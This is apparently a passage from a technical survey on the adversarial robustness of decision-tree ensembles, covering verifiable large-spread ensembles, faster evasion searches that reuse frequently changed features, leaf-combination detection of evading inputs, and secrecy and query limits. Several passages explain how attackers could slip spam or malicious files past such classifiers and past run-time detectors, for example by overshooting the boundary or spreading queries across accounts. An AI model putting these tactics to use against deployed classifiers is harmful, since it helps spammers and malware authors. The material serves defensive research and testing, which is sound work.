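In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) change the model to make it easier to verify. In their large-spread ensembles, any two thresholds for the same feature in different trees are more than twice the attacker's budget apart. The attacker can move a feature by at most the budget in either direction, so it can cross thresholds for that feature in at most one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore change different features, and the attacker can combine them without conflict.

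This makes the check simple if the ensemble predicts by majority vote. The verifier finds the smallest change that flips each tree, sorts these changes by size and combines the smallest ones until they flip a majority of the trees. For N nodes and m trees, this takes O(N + m log m) time.

The three-tree detector meets the condition only for budgets below 0.025, because its thresholds for each feature are 0.05 apart. Suppose Tree A's threshold moves to 0.3 and Tree B's to 0.6, and each tree has one vote. The thresholds are now 0.25 apart, so the detector meets the condition for a budget of 0.12. Flipping a tree's vote on the file at (0.62, 0.30) takes a change of 0.32 for Tree A, 0.30 for Tree B and 0.07 for Tree C. Only Tree C's vote can flip within the budget, so the majority stays the same.

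Ordinary forests rarely satisfy this rule. In preliminary tests, Calzavara and colleagues found that every pair of trees in their forests broke it, apparently because many trees use the same important features and thresholds. Their algorithm therefore trains more trees than it needs and adds them one by one, moving conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts and discarding a tree if the conflicts remain.

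On four data sets, Calzavara and colleagues verified the resulting models in seconds and found them more robust than ordinary forests, with some loss of accuracy that they consider acceptable. The rule limits how many trees can share a feature, so it is easier to satisfy when there are many features, and all four data sets have at least 254. With features from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.1, at most five trees can test the same feature. A forest of 100 trees for the tweet detector, which has 25 features, could therefore use little more than one feature per tree on average.

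*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* extends the approach to boosted models like those from LightGBM and reports accuracy comparable to the best existing models. It also confirms that verification of ordinary ensembles scales poorly with model size.

### What earlier evasions reveal

A tester usually has thousands of inputs to check against the same model. Cascioli and colleagues noticed that successful attacks keep changing the same features. They generated 10,000 evading inputs for each of two datasets, MNIST and webspam, and in both cases fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the inputs.

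They use this to narrow later searches:

1. Attack 100 inputs with no restriction and count how often each feature changes.
2. Keep the 5% of features that change most often, and fix all the others at their original values.
3. Remove every branch that the input can no longer reach, and attack the smaller trees.
4. If this misses too many evading inputs on another 100 examples, expand the set of features, up to 40% of the total.

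Any evading input found with the smaller trees also evades the full model, because the removed branches don't affect how that input is classified. But a failed search doesn't rule out evasion of the full model. If the search on the three-tree detector may change only x2, Trees A and C become constants and the search finds no evasion, although changing both features would work. Cascioli and colleagues therefore also test a version that searches the full model whenever the narrow search fails or runs out of time.

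The table shows the time for 10,000 inputs with the exact attack and with Veritas.

| Attack and model | All features | Selected features | Selected, then all if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact**, XGBoost, MNIST | 20 min | 3.2 min | 3.6 min |
| **Exact**, forest, covtype | 5.6 h | 13 min | 51 min |
| **Veritas**, forest, road safety | 52 min | 1.5 min | 11.5 min |
| **Veritas**, forest, vehicle | 44 min | 7.5 min | 42 min |

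The narrow search was up to 35.9 times faster. It wrongly reported in 6.4% of cases on average, and 11.8% at most, that no evading input existed. These rates exclude searches that timed out. On the HIGGS forest, the narrow version of the exact attack had a miss rate of 1.4% but timed out on 69.6% of the inputs. The full search did not reach most of the inputs within its six-hour limit, so nobody knows how many evading inputs the narrow search missed there.

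The version with the fallback is safe for measuring how many inputs withstand attacks within a given budget, provided the full searches finish. It is less suitable for measuring minimal distances, because the closest evading input may require changing a feature outside the selected set. The result then overstates the model's robustness.

A spammer with many messages to disguise could learn from past successes in the same way. Cascioli and colleagues need the trees for their search, but counting which features changed requires only a record of successful evasions. An attacker without the trees could therefore focus later queries on those features, although Cascioli and colleagues didn't test this. Defenders can use the same list to choose which features to examine more closely, especially those that are easy to change.

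### Detecting unusual combinations of leaves

*Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022) presents a method meant to recognize evading inputs as they arrive, so that the model can decline to classify them. Such monitoring complements testing before deployment, which doesn't stop an attack already under way.

The idea is that a small change aimed at flipping a decision often produces a combination of leaves that no training example reached. An XGBoost model with just eight trees of depth 5, trained on about 20,600 examples of California housing data, had 385,214 valid combinations, so most were never reached in training.

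The detector compares a new input's leaf tuple with those of correctly classified training examples whose label matches the model's prediction for the input. The score is the number of trees in which the input and the closest example reach different leaves. If the score is above a chosen cutoff, the system flags the input. Computing the score took less than a millisecond per input on all eight data sets.

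Devos and colleagues tested the detector on XGBoost models, random forests and robustly trained forests. They mixed 500 evading inputs with up to 2,500 normal ones. The evading inputs included those closest to the original inputs and others with larger changes. The leaf score was the best of five methods overall, and in nearly all cases it caught more evading inputs than the others at the same false alarm rate.

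One of the other methods looks for disagreement among the trees. If p is the ensemble's probability for the positive class, its score is

1 − |2p − 1|,

which is 1 when the ensemble is evenly split and 0 when it is certain. In the attack on PDFrate, about 30% of the trees still voted "malicious" for a typical altered file, which gives a score of 0.6. All but three of the original files had a score of 0, so disagreement would have been a useful warning.

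But an attacker can avoid this warning by going farther past the boundary. On one data set, the disagreement score averaged 0.68 for the closest evading inputs but only 0.008 for those with larger changes. Normal inputs averaged 0.017, so the attacks with larger changes looked more trustworthy on average than ordinary data.

False alarms would matter more in deployment than in these tests, where at least one input in six was an attack. Suppose a service receives a million messages, 100 of which are evasion attempts. A detector that catches 90% of the attempts and has a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag 90 attempts and about 10,000 normal messages. Devos and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the cutoff may be difficult in practice.

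They also generated the evading inputs without trying to fool the detector. An attacker who knows about it can look for an evading input with a familiar leaf tuple. The region-based attack does this automatically, because it moves the input into a cell that contains a training example. If that example is in the reference set, the leaf score is 0 and no cutoff can catch the input.

The detector can still make evasion harder by ruling out cells closer to the original input. Its benefit against an informed attacker depends heavily on the model, since the region-based attack came close to the minimum on breast cancer but not on webspam. An attack that searches for the closest input with an acceptable leaf score would be a fairer test.

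### Limiting what the attacker can learn

An operator can also hide the trees, return labels without scores, or limit the number of queries. These measures make it harder to find an input near the minimal evasion distance, but they do not change that distance, because the trees' thresholds stay the same.

The exact and leaf-tuple attacks require access to the trees, so keeping the trees secret prevents these attacks unless the attacker can reconstruct the model. Label-only attacks needed much larger changes to the input on webspam, so an operator who tests only with them would mistake the protection provided by secrecy for robustness in the trees themselves.

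Removing the scores stops attacks such as ZOO and Square Attack from working as designed. That leaves label-only attacks, some of which need thousands of queries per input. A limit of 100 queries per account would interrupt such a search, but a spammer with many accounts could divide the queries among them. A refusal from a run-time detector can also show the attacker that an input looked suspicious. The operator can avoid this by giving the same response to refused and blocked inputs.

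Query limits do little against an attacker who prepares the entire attack offline, as Šrndić and Laskov did with PDFrate. Secrecy no longer protects the model once it leaks or the operator has to install it on customers' computers, where an attacker can extract the trees. An attacker who has the trees can run the leaf-tuple attack in a fraction of a second.
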